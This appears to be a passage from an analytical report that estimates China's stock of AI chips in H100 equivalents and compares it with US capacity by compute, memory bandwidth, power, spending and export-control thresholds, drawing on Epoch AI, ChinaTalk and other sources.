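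The low case assumes no smuggling in 2026 and no growth in remote access since spring. The high case assumes that smuggling continues at the 2025 rate and that remote access grows by the same amount each month from May 2026, reaching the level the Institute for Progress expected by the end of 2027. Each H200 counts once, as a legal import, wherever it is.

These cases cover only what happened in 2026 and don't include the uncertainty in the spring estimates, so the true range is wider than 3.7 to 4.6 million. About a quarter of the increase in domestic chips comes from assuming that Huawei and smaller makers kept up their early pace after July, and no sales data yet confirm that they did so in the autumn.

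The institute's own total for 2026 matches the high case, but it puts more of the computing power, about 3.6 million H100e, inside China.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Published figures for China's share range from just over 5% to about 15%, partly because they count different chips. Tao gave the highest figure in November 2025, citing Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, rented foreign machines and chips from every Chinese maker except Huawei. A later count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up. By that count, China has about 10% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 and the United States has 72%.

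Counting the omitted chips closes most of the gap between the 5% and 10% figures. At the end of 2025, the world total was about 20 million H100e. Legal imports and Huawei's chips made up 5.8% of that in ChinaTalk's count, and the smaller Chinese makers added 1%. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips adds 3.3%, for a total of about 10%.

ChinaTalk's total of 2.84 million, which includes remote access, is 14% of the same 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use. Dividing Chinese chips sold by world chips in operation would wrongly raise China's share to 18%.

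The world total has also grown quickly since then. Chipmakers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace continued, the world had about 33 million H100e by mid-2026 and 49 million by the end of November. Chinese firms could then use 7–9% of the world's computing power, down from 14%, even though they had gained hundreds of thousands of chips.

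Epoch AI's customs method gives a higher estimate of China's stock. If its 10% share applies to all 33 million H100e at mid-2026, China had 3.3 million inside its borders. ChinaTalk's count carried forward to June gives 2.2 to 2.4 million, and MIIT's figure for that month converts to 2.2 million. Epoch AI's estimate may be higher because trade records include chips that other methods miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. The smuggling estimates may already include those chips, so adding them again could count them twice.

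### How far ahead the United States is

Unless a row describes something else, the next table compares chips in the United States with ChinaTalk's count for spring 2026. The US figure is taken as 72% of the 20 million H100e. The ratios are rough.

| Measure | US lead | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed of chips in each country | 8 times | How much training each country could host |
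| Arithmetic speed, adding China's remote access | 5 times | What Chinese developers can use now |
| Memory bandwidth of chips in each country | 4 times | How many users each could serve |
| Rated power of the chips | 4 times | How much electricity the chips need |
| Spending in 2026 | 6 to 10 times | How much each is investing in growth |
| Computing power added in 2026 | 21 to 28 times | Where the overall ratio is heading |

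The first row is already out of date because American buyers took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026 (last row), according to 蕃新聞, a Taiwanese news site that reported on Epoch AI's data. If they kept that share through November, the United States would have gained about 23 million H100e and China about 1 million. The American lead in arithmetic speed would then have grown from 8 times to about 13 times.

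Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10% imply that the United States leads by a factor of only about seven. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* but doesn't specify what it measures. The customs data and the source-by-source count therefore give different estimates of the lead, mostly because they give different totals for China's chips.

The gap is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, because China has so many H20s. Nvidia rates the H20's memory at 4 terabytes a second, so China's 1.5 million H20s have as much bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s, eight times their total in H100e. China's Nvidia and Huawei chips together have the bandwidth of about 3.4 million H100s. The American figure in the table is based on one H100's worth of bandwidth per H100e, which is about right for the H100, B200 and B300.

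Bandwidth is a better guide than computing power to how many AI agents a country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) linked a tenfold American lead in computing power to ten times as many "AI workers", but measured by bandwidth, the lead was closer to fourfold in spring 2026. Bandwidth alone probably understates the lead for agents, because they also depend on fast links between chips, which are much better in newer systems. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Most of the new systems went to the United States.

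Comparing power use makes China look closer to the United States in computing capacity than it is. China's chips need about 2.3 gigawatts at their rated power, if each H20, Ascend 910B and smaller Chinese chip draws 400 watts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's first 15 million H100e needed just over 10 gigawatts. On these figures, China uses nearly twice as much power for each H100e as the world average. Epoch AI advises roughly doubling the chip power to estimate the total for whole sites.

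Spending comparisons are easy to get wrong because the periods and companies often differ. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in one year with the $53 billion that one Chinese company, Alibaba, planned to spend over three years. From April to September 2026, Alibaba actually spent at a rate of about $35 billion a year.

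Because chip prices differ, equal spending also buys unequal amounts of computing. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 costs roughly $40,000, or about $18,000 per H100e. At Huawei's September prices, a 950DT costs about $73,000 per H100e and a 950PR about $23,000. Epoch AI had assumed a 950DT price of $20,000 per chip, which would give it the same memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300. At Huawei's September price, it provides about half as much.

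National totals also don't show how concentrated the best chips are. ChinaTalk illustrates this with two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a few well-connected data centres. The other has about 7 million mostly weak chips, with its 50,000 best scattered over several sites. Only the first can train the next generation of models. Among real developers, Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than all Chinese firms together could use, at home or abroad, a few months later.

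The choice of measure can also determine whether China would exceed a legal limit. In December 2025, Representative John Moolenaar proposed capping China's AI computing power at 10% of America's, ChinaTalk reports. In spring 2026, China's share was 9% of the American total without smuggled chips, 13% with them, and 20% when remote access was also counted. Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, avoids this problem by regulating individual chips. It would allow exports of chips up to 10% faster than the best that China can make at scale, so officials would need to test a Chinese chip instead of counting millions of chips.
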